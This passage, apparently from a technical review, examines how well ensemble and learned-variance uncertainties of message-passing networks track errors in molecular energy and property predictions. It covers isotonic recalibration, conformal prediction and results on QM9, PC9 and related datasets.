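for any two molecules A and B. Their order stays the same, and so do the Spearman correlation with the errors and the confidence curve. Isotonic regression is only non-decreasing, so it can turn a difference into a tie but never reverse it. If someone can afford 500 DFT calculations and 1,500 molecules share the highest uncertainty, the recalibrated values don't help to choose among them. The raw variances still rank these molecules, so it makes sense to keep them for selection.

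Recalibration can therefore correct the size of the uncertainties, but it can't add information that the spread lacks. The two imaginary molecules from earlier both had a spread of 0.00008 eV². The familiar one had an expected squared error of 0.00012 eV², and the one that was wrong in every run had 0.25002 eV². Any function of the spread gives both the same uncertainty. If the calibration set contains equal numbers of each kind, the recalibrated variance is about 0.125 eV², or an uncertainty of 0.35 eV. This is correct for the two kinds together, but it is about 30 times the familiar kind's typical error of 0.011 eV and well below the other kind's 0.5 eV.

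If the spread had no relation to the error, isotonic regression would give almost every molecule the same variance. The ENCE could then look excellent while the dispersion fell towards zero. Scaling every uncertainty by a single factor doesn't change the dispersion, so the problem would still show up in the ENCE.

### Adding information about the molecule

To improve the ranking, recalibration needs information besides the uncertainty. One way to include it is a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function in which similar inputs have similar outputs. *Distribution Calibration for Regression* (2019) uses one to adjust the three parameters of a curve that corrects predicted probabilities. The parameters depend on both the predicted value and its uncertainty, and each prediction borrows information from similar ones in the calibration set. *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty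 Calibration for Regression and Object Detection* (2022) has a simpler version, GP-Normal, which multiplies the variance by a factor $w$:

$$\log w\sim\text{GP}(0,k)$$

The function $k$ measures how similar two predictions are. Because the process has a mean of zero, $w$ tends towards 1, meaning no correction, where there are no similar calibration data. Two molecules with equal variances but different predicted energies can now get different factors. This could address the fault in the Transition1x energies if the calibration set covers those energies. However, the fit is more complicated and can overfit in more ways.

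Bin-wise scaling, which Frenkel and Goldberger proposed for medical images, is easier. We sort the calibration molecules into bins and multiply the variances in each bin by that bin's mean squared z-score. (Pernot's formula has the inverse of this factor, apparently a misprint.) With one bin, this is the same as scaling all the variances by a single factor. With one molecule per bin, each molecule's uncertainty becomes its own absolute error, so the scaling is useless for new molecules.

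Pernot tested many versions on Busk and colleagues' raw QM9 data, fitting the factors on the 10,000 validation molecules and applying them to the test set. Some versions sorted the molecules by uncertainty, and others sorted them by mass to try to improve adaptivity. Pernot scored the results by dividing the molecules into 100 groups and averaging $|\ln\langle Z^2\rangle|$ over them. A score of 0.2 means the mean squared z-scores are typically about 20% from 1. Even perfect uncertainties would score about 0.1 because of chance.

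| Recalibration | Score by mass, calibration set | Score by mass, test set | Score by uncertainty, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 1.27 | 1.39 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 40 bins by uncertainty | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 80 bins by mass | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 20 × 20 bins by both | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Using forty bins by uncertainty worked about as well as isotonic regression. Using eighty bins by mass gave nearly perfect results on the calibration set but the worst of the four methods on the test set, even when judged by mass. The factors must have fitted chance features of the calibration molecules. Many QM9 molecules have the same mass, so neighbouring bins can hold molecules of equal mass but get different factors.

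Using both variables improved the score by mass on the test set, but it worsened the score by uncertainty and left the overall mean squared z-score off by almost 20%. This isn't surprising, because 400 bins leave only 25 calibration molecules for each factor. Pernot concluded that simple recalibration is unlikely to achieve both consistency and adaptivity, and considered changes to the training loss more promising.

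In *Explainable uncertainty quantifications for deep learning-based molecular property prediction*, Yang and Li (2023) trained ensembles of 30 message-passing networks, then recalibrated them by retraining only the layers that output the variances. The likelihood loss for retraining uses the ensemble's mean prediction and average learned variance, so the variance can adapt to the ensemble's errors, which are smaller than those of single networks. The predictions and their spread across the ensemble do not change. Because the retrained layers receive the molecule's features, this method can also change how molecules rank by learned variance.

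On QM9 enthalpies, the ENCE of the learned variance fell from 0.2507 to 0.1772 for a standard network and from 0.3094 to 0.2120 for one that predicts a separate variance for each atom. The second network's average gap between the stated and observed coverage of its confidence intervals fell much further, from 0.1635 to 0.0129. Its learned variance was then about right over the whole test set, but at a given level of uncertainty it was still off by about a fifth on average. The benefit depends on how much averaging improves the predictions. On a small lipophilicity dataset, the ensemble was no more accurate than a single network, and retraining left the ENCE practically unchanged (0.3683 before, 0.3704 after).

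*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) also fits the variance after training, using the trained network's internal features. On QM9, this method had the best average rank for likelihood and calibration error among the methods compared. For U₀ and three closely related energies, its ensemble version was the only method whose uncertainties were well calibrated and varied from molecule to molecule.

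### Conformal prediction

All these methods can fail on new molecules even if they fit the calibration set perfectly. Conformal prediction offers a guarantee, but for intervals rather than variances. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ho, Ortner and Wang, 2025) describes the standard procedure. For each of the $N$ calibration molecules, we divide the absolute error by the stated uncertainty $u$, then sort the ratios in increasing order. If the intervals should contain a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the true values, we take the ratio at position $\lceil(N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up, and call it $\hat q$. The interval for a new molecule is then $\mu_*\pm\hat q\,u$.

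With 10,000 calibration molecules and a target of 90%, $\hat q$ is the 9,001st smallest ratio. Suppose it is 0.8. A molecule with a stated uncertainty of 0.017 eV then gets an interval of ±0.014 eV. The probability that the interval contains the true value satisfies

$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P\big(|y-\mu_*|\le\hat q\,u\big)\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{N+1}$$

which here means between 90% and 90.01%. (The upper limit assumes that no two ratios are equal.)

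The argument assumes only that the calibration molecules and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It doesn't require a normal distribution or accurate uncertainties. Under exchangeability, the new molecule's ratio is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ places in the combined list, so it has a 9,001/10,001 chance of being among the first 9,001. A random split of QM9 meets this condition, but new kinds of molecules generally don't.

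The guarantee also applies only on average. An overall coverage of 90% could mean 99% for light molecules and 81% for equally many heavy ones. Since $\hat q$ is the same for every molecule, recalibration also doesn't change how the molecules rank by uncertainty. Class-based conformal prediction addresses both problems by calculating a separate $\hat q$ for each class of inputs, with a guarantee for each class. But every class then needs enough calibration data.

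### A factor for every atom

Ho and colleagues replace the classes with a small neural network. It takes the features that an interatomic potential has computed for an atom's surroundings and outputs a factor $q(X)$ for that atom's force uncertainty. Training minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,\Big|\,q(X_i)\,\sigma_i-|E_i|\,\Big|$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the raw uncertainty, $|E_i|$ is the size of the force error, and the weight $w_i$ is higher for larger errors. They tested the method on MACE-MP-0, a message-passing potential trained on a broad materials database. The raw uncertainties came from this single network, not an ensemble. For lithium chloride, they used 10% of the structures for calibration and obtained these rank correlations between uncertainty and error:

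| Method | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Raw uncertainty | 0.386 |
| One conformal factor | 0.386 |
| One factor for each of four classes | 0.420 |
| Flexible factor | 0.589 |

The first two values are identical because scaling by a single factor doesn't change the order. The improvement also carried over to atoms absent from the calibration set. After calibration on catalyst surfaces without platinum, the linear correlation on surfaces with platinum rose from 0.347 to 0.677. In a simulation, the method identified the structure with the largest force error in 70% of 12-picosecond windows, compared with 30% for the raw uncertainty. With one DFT calculation every 4 picoseconds, each window contains only about three structures, so guessing would succeed about a third of the time. The percentages suggest there were only about ten windows.

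Recalibration brought modest gains on two large materials datasets, MPtraj and MATPES. Ho and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the calibration and test data, which left less to correct. Recalibration takes only 0.02% of the total evaluation time.

The main drawback is that the exact coverage guarantee no longer holds. The output also changes meaning. Without the weights, the loss would push $q\sigma$ towards the median absolute error, which for a normally distributed error in one dimension is only 0.67 standard deviations. The weights push it higher by an amount that depends on the errors, so the result would need a further correction before a z-score test. In effect, the small network learns to predict the error, partly from the raw uncertainty.

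Recalibration requires many known errors, which are easier to get for forces because one DFT calculation can give the force on every atom. In a test on 2,000 molecules, Ho and colleagues had about 90,000 atoms, and the results levelled off after roughly 25 to 50 calibration structures. But a calculation gives only one total energy, and they expect energies to be harder to calibrate, partly because calibration sets are usually small.

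## Does the uncertainty track the error on molecules like those in training?

The easiest test for an uncertainty estimate is a random split. Researchers randomly divide one dataset into training, calibration and test molecules, so a correction fitted to the calibration molecules should also work on the test molecules. An ensemble whose uncertainties fail this test is unlikely to do well on new kinds of molecules.

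### Three random splits

Busk and colleagues trained three ensembles of five networks, two on QM9 (one for U₀, one for E) and one on PC9. Each time they fitted isotonic regression to 10,000 validation molecules and then applied it to the test set:

| | QM9, U₀ | QM9, E | PC9, E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training molecules | 110,000 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Test molecules | 13,885 | 13,885 | 9,234 |
| Mean absolute error (eV) | 0.0094 | 0.0101 | 0.0199 |
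| RMSE (eV) | 0.0313 | 0.0342 | 0.0844 |
| Root mean squared uncertainty (eV) | 0.0275 | 0.0270 | 0.0612 |
| Average scaling factor | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| ENCE | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.065 |
| Dispersion (CV) | 1.89 | 1.73 | 2.20 |

All three mean errors are well within chemical accuracy (0.043 eV). The error on PC9 is about twice as large as on QM9, which Busk and colleagues attribute to PC9's greater diversity and the smaller training set. The scaling factors are close to 0.3 in all three experiments, so the raw variances were roughly three times too large. This is mainly because averaging makes the ensemble more accurate than its members.

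After recalibration, the stated uncertainty and the actual error differ by 5 to 7% in a typical bin, which is good but not perfect. Even perfect uncertainties would give an ENCE of about 0.015 on the QM9 test set and 0.019 on the PC9 test set, assuming ten bins and normally distributed errors. Extreme errors raise these values, and tied uncertainties make the ENCE depend slightly on the order of the molecules, so part of the difference between the measured ENCE and these values may not be real miscalibration.

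The dispersion shows that the ensembles achieve this while giving different molecules different uncertainties. For U₀, a CV of 1.89 and a root mean square of 0.0275 eV imply an average uncertainty of 0.013 eV with a standard deviation of 0.024 eV. A standard deviation this far above the average means that a few molecules have very large uncertainties. According to *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, only 980 of the 13,885 test molecules have uncertainties above about 0.02 eV. The uncertainties of the other 93% vary much less than the CV suggests.

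### A few molecules carry most of the error

The errors are just as uneven. The RMSE is 3.3 times the mean absolute error for U₀ on QM9 and 4.2 times on PC9. If the errors followed one normal distribution, the ratio would be 1.25.

Many of the molecules with large errors also have large uncertainties. On PC9, Busk and colleagues found that removing the most uncertain 20% of molecules almost halved the mean absolute error. Those molecules must therefore account for nearly 60% of the total absolute error, with an average error about six times that of the rest. On QM9, removing just the most uncertain 10% reduced the error considerably. Pernot plotted the RMSE for the same U₀ predictions, and it fell sharply from 0.031 eV to below 0.015 eV when a small group with the largest uncertainties was removed. Since the RMSE is based on squared errors, this group must have contributed more than three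 quarters of the total squared error.

These molecules also make it harder to judge whether the uncertainties are the right size. For E on QM9, the uncertainties look too small when the RMSE is compared with the root mean squared uncertainty, since the RMSE is about 26% larger, but they look right by the mean squared z-score, which is 0.97 with a 95% interval from 0.94 to 1.01.

Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, traced this conflict to the largest uncertainties. A molecule with a large error and a large uncertainty has an ordinary z-score, but it can dominate both the mean squared error and the mean squared uncertainty. The 26% gap is very poorly determined, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 68%. When Pernot removed the 5% of molecules with the largest uncertainties, the two tests agreed much better.

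The z-score test is safer here. In simulations with correct uncertainties and normally distributed random factors, it accepted the uncertainties about 95% of the time, as it should. The comparison of the two mean squares accepted them less than 80% of the time when the uncertainties had the most extreme distribution. Both tests became unreliable when the z-scores had very heavy tails. The z-scores for QM9 are just inside the limit Pernot suggests.

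The ENCE has a related weakness because it gives every bin the same weight. On PC9, the RMSE of the whole test set is 38% larger than the root mean squared uncertainty, yet the ENCE is only 0.065. If nine of ten bins matched perfectly and the gap came entirely from the most uncertain bin, the RMSE in that bin would be about 40% larger than its root mean squared uncertainty, but this would add only 0.04 to the ENCE. A low ENCE is therefore weak evidence that the uncertainty is accurate for the molecules with the largest errors, which matter most to someone who wants to avoid bad predictions.

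### Learned variance at the low end, spread at the high end

Busk and colleagues recalibrated the total variance, which combines the spread between the networks' predictions with the learned variance. Where the uncertainty is low, the networks agree closely and the learned variance makes up most of the total. Where it is high, the spread is relatively large. The low ENCE therefore shows that the two parts combined are well calibrated after recalibration. The spread was not tested alone on QM9 or PC9, so these results don't show whether it would work without the learned variance.

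Busk and colleagues interpret the high spread of some test molecules as a sign that these are out-of-distribution. But the test set comes from a random split, so its molecules don't differ systematically from the training molecules, and "rare" or "difficult" would describe the high-spread ones better. Success on such molecules is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the spread also reveals classes of molecules that are missing from the training data.

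Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich (2025), in *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the two parts on a different property. They used about 11,000 small molecules with logP values that a program calculates from the structure, so the labels contain no measurement noise. For the spread, they trained three networks on bootstrapped data. For the learned variance, they trained one network with a second output, and for the combination they used three such networks. After isotonic regression, the linear correlations between uncertainty and absolute error on random test molecules were as follows for three standard designs of message-passing network:

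| Network | Spread | Learned variance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| GATv2 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| GIN | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Combining the spread with the learned variance worked better than using either alone, although for GIN it barely improved on the spread. Each result is an average of five repetitions, with standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.17, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The spread of three members is also very noisy, and it might have done better with a larger ensemble. The results still suggest that the two measures carry partly different information, since otherwise combining them would bring little benefit.

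### What more training data changes

Busk and colleagues also trained ensembles for U₀ on smaller parts of QM9. As expected, errors fell with more training data. The ENCE was already low with relatively small training sets and hardly changed as they grew, but the dispersion clearly increased.

This pattern makes sense because isotonic regression can correct the size of the uncertainties at any level of accuracy, but the differences between molecules have to come from the raw variances. The dispersion probably grows because, with more data, the networks learn common structures very well while rare ones remain difficult, which makes both the errors and the uncertainties more uneven.

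An ensemble trained on few molecules can therefore have the same ENCE as one trained on many and still be less useful to a user. Its uncertainties give a fair idea of the typical error but are less helpful for identifying which predictions to distrust.

### Too cautious about light molecules

Pernot obtained the U₀ predictions from Busk and tested them for adaptivity, which the original study had not done. On average, the recalibrated uncertainties are about right, since the variance of the z-scores is 0.96, with a standard error of 0.02. The mean z-score is practically zero, so the predictions are neither too high nor too low overall.

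How reliable the uncertainties are depends on the molecule's mass. They are mostly reliable between 120 and 130 daltons (Da), where most QM9 molecules fall, but 40 to 80% too large below 120 Da. Above 130 Da they appear to be about 20% too small, though Pernot warns that this range contains too few molecules for a firm conclusion.

*Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* measures how widespread such problems are by dividing the test set into 100 bins of about 139 molecules. A bin passes if the 95% interval for its mean squared z-score contains 1, so about 95 bins should pass if the uncertainties are perfect. The results depend on how we sort the molecules:

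| Sorted by | Bins that pass |
|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | 86% |
| Molecular mass | 60% |
| Fraction of heteroatoms | 62% |

The uncertainties are therefore fairly consistent but not adaptive. They tend to be too large for light molecules and also for molecules with a heteroatom fraction below a tenth. Mass and heteroatom fraction are practically uncorrelated in this dataset, so low mass does not explain the second problem.

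*Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* does not explain why light molecules are affected. One plausible reason is that the correction depends only on the raw variance, as with the Transition1x energies. Molecules from the main mass range make up most of the calibration set, so they largely determine the correction. If light molecules have smaller errors at the same raw variance, their recalibrated uncertainties will be too large.

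Overestimating the uncertainty is safer than underestimating it, but it can lead to unnecessary DFT calculations. Suppose a user runs DFT whenever the uncertainty exceeds 0.015 eV. A light molecule with a typical error of 0.010 eV and an uncertainty that is 60% too large would be listed at 0.016 eV, so the user would recalculate it. If the underestimates above 130 Da are real, the user would also fail to recalculate some heavy molecules that need it.

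### More large errors than a normal distribution predicts

Busk and colleagues describe each energy with a normal distribution, and their quantile calibration curve for U₀ is close to the diagonal but doesn't quite match it. When Pernot replaced the normal distribution with a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, the curve matched the diagonal perfectly.

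The difference is small for ordinary errors and large for extreme ones. If the errors follow this t distribution exactly, we can calculate how many of the 13,885 test molecules should have an error above a given multiple of their stated uncertainty:

| Error larger than | Normal distribution | t distribution, four degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × uncertainty | 4,406 | 3,196 |
| 2 × uncertainty | 632 | 658 |
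| 3 × uncertainty | 37 | 184 |
| 4 × uncertainty | 1 | 67 |

Under both distributions, about 95% of the DFT energies lie within two uncertainties of the prediction. But about one molecule in 200 has an error larger than four uncertainties, so it would be wrong to assume that such errors practically never happen.

Pernot suggests that the small ensemble could explain the shape. Dividing a normally distributed error by a standard deviation estimated from five values gives a t distribution with exactly four degrees of freedom. Recalibration corrects the size of the uncertainties but leaves this shape. (The other suggested cause is a particular Bayesian prior for the variance, but the loss function that trained these networks contains no such prior.)

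The match with five members may be partly a coincidence. For most molecules the uncertainty is low and comes mainly from the learned variance, and the argument doesn't apply to that variance. Other methods also give similar values. Pernot fitted the squared z-scores of several datasets with a related distribution and found 3.95 degrees of freedom for E on QM9 and 4.91 for a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) that predicts properties of perovskite crystals.

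Heavy tails also arise when molecules with the same predicted uncertainty have different typical errors, because a mixture of narrow and wide normal distributions produces more extreme values than a single normal distribution of the same variance. This probably happens on QM9, where isotonic regression assigns exactly the same uncertainty to large groups of molecules.

### A ranking good enough for active learning

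In active learning, researchers repeatedly run DFT on the molecules with the most uncertain predictions and add the results to the training data. Ranking the molecules well by uncertainty matters more for this than getting the size of each uncertainty exactly right. Pernot concludes that the QM9 uncertainties can be used for this "without a second thought".

The confidence curve for U₀ based on the mean absolute error falls steadily, but it differs from the reference curve for correct uncertainties if that reference assumes normal errors. The agreement improves considerably if the reference assumes a t distribution instead. We would expect this, because for the same standard deviation the mean absolute error is 0.71 standard deviations under this t distribution and 0.80 under the normal one. The RMSE curve is closer to its reference even without this change. Small deviations remain in both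 cases.

The raw uncertainties already ranked the molecules well. Pernot also plotted their confidence curve, which fell sharply at first, because the largest uncertainties belonged to molecules with very large errors, and then fell steadily.

The conclusion is well supported for the few percent of molecules with the largest uncertainties, which active learning selects first. Among the rest, the uncertainties differ less, and overestimated uncertainties can rank light molecules above heavier ones with larger errors. Pernot did not run an active-learning experiment, so the confidence curves show that the uncertainties are suitable for active learning, but they don't show how many DFT calculations using them would save.

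### Eight equivariant networks and a different property

Garain, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Molecular Machine Learning*, test the spread alone, using networks with no second output for a variance. They predicted another QM9 property, the electronic spatial extent, which measures how far a molecule's electrons reach from its centre. Its unit is the square of the bohr, a₀², where one bohr is 0.53 Å. Their ensemble consists of eight equivariant message-passing networks, which also update internal atom positions that rotate with the molecule. The networks had different random starting parameters and different hyperparameters.

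The spread was positively correlated with the absolute error, but it was much too large. Garain and colleagues measure this by the average gap between the stated coverage of prediction intervals and the share of true values that the intervals contain. Recalibration with isotonic regression reduced this calibration error from 0.27 to 0.01.

We can work out roughly what 0.27 means. Suppose that the errors are normally distributed and every uncertainty is $k$ times too large. The average coverage over all intervals is then the probability that one standard normal number is smaller in size than $k$ times another, while the average stated coverage is ½. The calibration error is therefore

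$$\text{CE}=\frac2\pi\arctan k-\frac12$$

A value of 0.27 corresponds to $k\approx2.6$, close to the factor of $\sqrt8\approx2.8$ we would expect for eight independent networks without any shared error. For this property, shared error thus seems small on average compared with the differences between training runs. The evidence is indirect, however, because the varied hyperparameters may also have increased the spread.

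After recalibration, Garain and colleagues also searched for the worst-calibrated subgroups of test molecules and found only small calibration errors. But this search could easily miss a fault like the one Pernot found for light molecules. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* considered a similar method and rejected it, partly because random groups rarely isolate a local problem.

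Raw spreads can also be too small. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) trained ensembles of five networks on squared error for eight other molecular datasets. Intervals meant to contain 90% of the true values contained only 34% to 84%. One of the datasets has just 272 training molecules, and with so little data, or with noisy labels, members can agree on wrong predictions. Raw uncertainties tend to be too large on QM9, but this doesn't hold for every dataset, so the correction needs to be refitted for each one.

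### The comparison with evidential regression

Garain and colleagues compared the ensemble with deep evidential regression, which needs only one network. This network outputs four numbers that describe a distribution over possible means and variances, and both the prediction and its uncertainty follow from them. The results for the electronic spatial extent were:

| | Evidential regression | Ensemble of eight |
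|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, raw | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Calibration error, recalibrated | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Sharpness, raw (a₀²) | 19.05 | 3.28 |
| Predictions that pass the confidence filter | 3,307 | 37 |

The evidential network attributed most of its uncertainty to noise in the data, although QM9 has almost none. Garain and colleagues explain that the network's loss function doesn't determine how the total uncertainty divides into the two kinds, so they judge only the total.

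Sharpness measures only how large the uncertainties are, not whether larger uncertainties go with larger errors. The ensemble's lower sharpness therefore does not by itself show that it is better at separating good predictions from bad ones, although it has been interpreted that way. The comparison is also of limited use because it was made before recalibration, when both methods' uncertainties were still the wrong size.

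The confidence filter keeps a prediction if twice its uncertainty is below 1 a₀². For the evidential network, none of the 13,083 test predictions passed with the original uncertainties, and 3,307 passed with the recalibrated ones. Of these, 86 (2.6%) had errors of at least 1 a₀², compared with about 12% of the whole test set. The filter also rejected 8,240 predictions with errors below 1 a₀².

Only 37 of the ensemble's predictions passed the filter, and Garain and colleagues conclude that evidential regression is better at finding predictions to trust. But the comparison doesn't show which method ranks the predictions better. Dividing the ensemble's raw sharpness of 3.28 a₀² by the estimated factor of 2.6 gives a typical uncertainty of about 1.3 a₀², well above the filter's limit of 0.5 a₀². A stricter or looser limit could give a very different result. A fairer test would keep the same number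 of predictions from each method, such as the 3,000 with the lowest uncertainty, and compare their errors.

### Active learning on distorted geometries

Garain and colleagues tested active learning on a single molecule, acrolein, whose two main shapes, *trans* and *cis*, differ by a rotation about a bond. The dataset contains 50,000 distorted geometries of each shape and 20,000 geometries in between. Their ensemble consists of eight ANI networks, which compute each atom's energy from a fixed description of its surroundings. These networks don't pass messages, so the experiment is better evidence about recalibration than about the networks in the rest of this section.

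The ensemble trained on 45,000 *trans* geometries. Its energy uncertainties were slightly too large, with calibration errors of 0.11 on the *trans* test geometries and 0.10 on the intermediate ones. The uncertainties of the force norm, which is the length of the force vector, were far too large, with a calibration error of 0.37 on both sets. Isotonic regression reduced this to 0.01. (The conclusion of the paper calls the raw uncertainties underestimated, but its results show the opposite.)

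Multiplying the force uncertainties by a single factor of 0.208 worked about as well, which means they were 4.8 times too large. The arctangent formula gives the same result for a calibration error of 0.37. Averaging eight independent networks would explain only a factor of 2.8, so there must be another cause, perhaps the differences in design between the ensemble members.

The size of the uncertainties mattered because the researchers regarded a force prediction as reliable only if twice its uncertainty was below a fixed limit of 10 kcal/mol/Å. Only 3 geometries met this condition before recalibration. After recalibration with isotonic regression, 4,546 did, and 61 of those had errors above the limit. For energies, with a limit of 1 kcal/mol, the number that met the condition rose only from 5,226 to 5,904, and the number of those with errors above the limit rose from 11 to 46.

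They then retrained the ensemble in two ways. In one run they added all 10,045 geometries from a region where the raw uncertainties were high. In the other they left out the 4,546 that were reliable according to the recalibrated uncertainties and added only 5,499. Both ensembles faced the same test geometries from a separate region:

| Training data | Energy RMSE (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|
| 45,000 *trans* geometries | 3.03 |
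| The same plus 10,045 | 0.26 |
| The same plus 5,499 | 0.23 |

Recalibration saved 45% of the additional DFT calculations without loss of accuracy. The saving came from applying a fixed limit to uncertainties of the right size, not from a better ranking. With the raw uncertainties, a limit about five times as high would have selected nearly the same geometries, but finding that limit would have required comparing uncertainties with errors first. The experiment also did not include a run with 5,499 geometries chosen at random from the same region, so we can't tell how much selecting by uncertainty helped.

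### Dipole moments and orbital energies

How useful the uncertainties are may also depend on the property. Teufel and colleagues tested GATv2 networks on four QM9 properties: the energy of the highest occupied orbital (HOMO), the energy of the lowest unoccupied orbital (LUMO), the gap between these energies, and the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is distributed in a molecule. The uncertainty combines the spread of three networks' predictions with their learned variance.

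Their main measure shows how much the mean error falls when they discard uncertain predictions. Let $\Gamma(\xi)$ be the mean absolute error of the molecules whose variance is below a fraction $\xi$ of the largest variance in the test set. The score is

$$\int_0^1\frac{\Gamma(1)-\Gamma(\xi)}{\max_\xi\Gamma(\xi)}\,d\xi$$

It is about 0 if the uncertainties are unrelated to the errors. Teufel and colleagues describe 0.5 as the result of a perfect correlation, but this isn't an upper limit, since some of their other tests gave higher scores. On random test molecules from QM9 they found:

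| Property | R² of the predictions | Correlation of uncertainty and error | Filtering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dipole moment | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| HOMO energy | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| LUMO energy | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Gap | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

R² is the share of the variation in a property that the predictions explain. By the filtering score, the uncertainties are about twice as useful for the dipole moment as for the orbital energies, but the correlations are nearly the same for all four properties.

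The disagreement probably arises because the score sets its threshold as a fraction of the largest variance instead of a fraction of the molecules. If one molecule has ten times the variance of the next most uncertain one, every threshold between 0.1 and 1 removes only that molecule. Nine tenths of the score then depends on a single prediction, however well the others are ranked. Properties with a few extreme uncertainties can therefore get low scores. The correlation is also sensitive to extreme values, but together the two measures give little reason to think that the ranking is twice as good for dipole moments.

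Unlike the other properties, the dipole moment depends strongly on how a molecule's polar bonds are oriented in space, and these networks received only atoms and bonds, not coordinates. This would help to explain the lower R². It also gives the learned variance a pattern to fit, because the missing geometry matters much more for a flexible molecule with several polar groups than for a simple hydrocarbon, and a network can distinguish the two from their bonds alone.

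## Do message-passing networks disagree enough for the spread to matter?

The spread can indicate an error only if separately trained networks make noticeably different predictions. Vieira and colleagues argue that message-passing networks rarely do. In their experiments, networks with different random starting parameters learned nearly the same function, so an ensemble added little to the uncertainty estimate of a single network. They call this "epistemic collapse".

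### Eight datasets

The first experiment used a road network, where the task was to predict traffic speeds at places without a measurement. The baseline, a single normal distribution fitted to the training speeds and used everywhere, had a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 1.37. An ensemble of five message-passing networks predicted the speeds more accurately, but its NLL was 2.39, much worse than the baseline and hardly better than one network's 2.51. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at places with measurements, where it should be lowest. A Bayesian version of the network, which draws its weights from a learned distribution, reached 1.32, so message passing doesn't rule out useful uncertainties.

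The other seven datasets are two citation networks (Cora and CiteSeer), three other networks of people or web pages (Tolokers2, Artnetviews and Chameleon), and two collections of molecules (MolHIV and QM9). Vieira and colleagues measured the gain from an ensemble as $\exp(\text{NLL}_{\text{one}}-\text{NLL}_{\text{ensemble}})$, the factor by which it raises the typical probability of a test label. The gain was about 1% or less for classification and typically about 5% for regression, with a maximum of 14% on Chameleon. Published image benchmarks show gains of about 20%. Ensembles of ten neural networks gave nearly the same results as ensembles of five. When the test nodes came from more densely connected parts of a network than the training nodes, the errors grew but the gains stayed below 3%.

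### The QM9 test

For QM9, Vieira and colleagues deliberately used only 5% of the molecules, about 6,700 in all, to see how ensembles behave when data are scarce. The target was the HOMO–LUMO gap. Their graph convolutional networks (GCNs), a simple design in which each atom takes a weighted average of its neighbours' features, received no 3D coordinates. The results are averages over ten repetitions:

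| | Same distribution for all molecules | One network | Five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 1.404 | 0.833 | 0.803 |
| RMSE (eV) | 1.268 | 0.384 | 0.362 |
| Calibration error | 0.070 | 0.568 | 0.595 |

The ensemble's predictions were 6% more accurate than a single network's, and its likelihood gain was 3%. But its calibration error, defined here as twice the miscalibration area, was slightly higher.

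To find out where the gain came from, Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's mean prediction but replaced its variance with either the variance of a randomly chosen member or the average learned variance without the spread. On QM9 and Artnetviews, both versions scored almost the same as the full ensemble, so the gain came from averaging the predictions, and the spread contributed practically nothing. On Chameleon, the scores differed somewhat more.

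Vieira and colleagues also averaged the members' weights to make a single network, which predicted the gap on QM9 about as badly as the baseline that ignores the molecule. The members' weights were therefore quite different, even though their predictions were similar.

### Uncertainties that were already too large

The table shows a weakness in the QM9 comparison. A calibration error of 0.595 means that stated and observed coverage differ by 0.30 on average. If the errors are roughly normal, the arctangent formula from the previous section implies that the uncertainties were too large or too small by a factor of about three.

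The negative log-likelihood (NLL) shows that the ensemble's uncertainties were too large. The baseline's NLL of 1.404 is close to the 1.42 that a correct normal distribution scores when the labels have a variance of 1, so the networks' scores must refer to gaps rescaled to that variance. On that scale, the ensemble's RMSE is 0.29. Uncertainties three times larger than the RMSE would give an NLL of about 0.8, and uncertainties three times smaller would give about 3.1. The reported value is 0.803. Using the RMSE as the uncertainty for every molecule would have scored about 0.17.

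The ensemble's typical stated uncertainty was therefore around 1.1 eV, almost as large as the variation of the gap itself. We can estimate the spread from Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, by which it equals the members' average squared error minus the ensemble's:

$$0.384^2-0.362^2\approx 0.016\ \text{eV}^2$$

This is about a seventieth of the total variance. Adding or removing such a small part could hardly change the likelihood, even if the spread had ranked the molecules well, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the spread was informative. Vieira and colleagues did not recalibrate the uncertainties or report how well the spread ranks molecules by error.

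The overly large variance also explains why the calibration error rose. Averaging reduces the squared error by the amount of the spread, and the ensemble formula adds the same amount to the stated variance. Tolloso and colleagues point out that this widens the gap between the squared error and the stated variance by twice the spread.

Lamb and Paige (2020), in *Bayesian GNNs for Molecular Property Prediction*, found both problems on the full QM9 dataset. Their bond-graph networks produced uncertainties that were too large, which they attributed to a few extreme errors inflating the learned noise level. They corrected for this by assuming that errors follow a t distribution. But averaging five training runs then increased the miscalibration area for all eight methods they tested, for example from 0.042 to 0.140 with ordinary training. Extreme errors may also have inflated the learned variance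 in Vieira and colleagues' test, but nobody has checked this.

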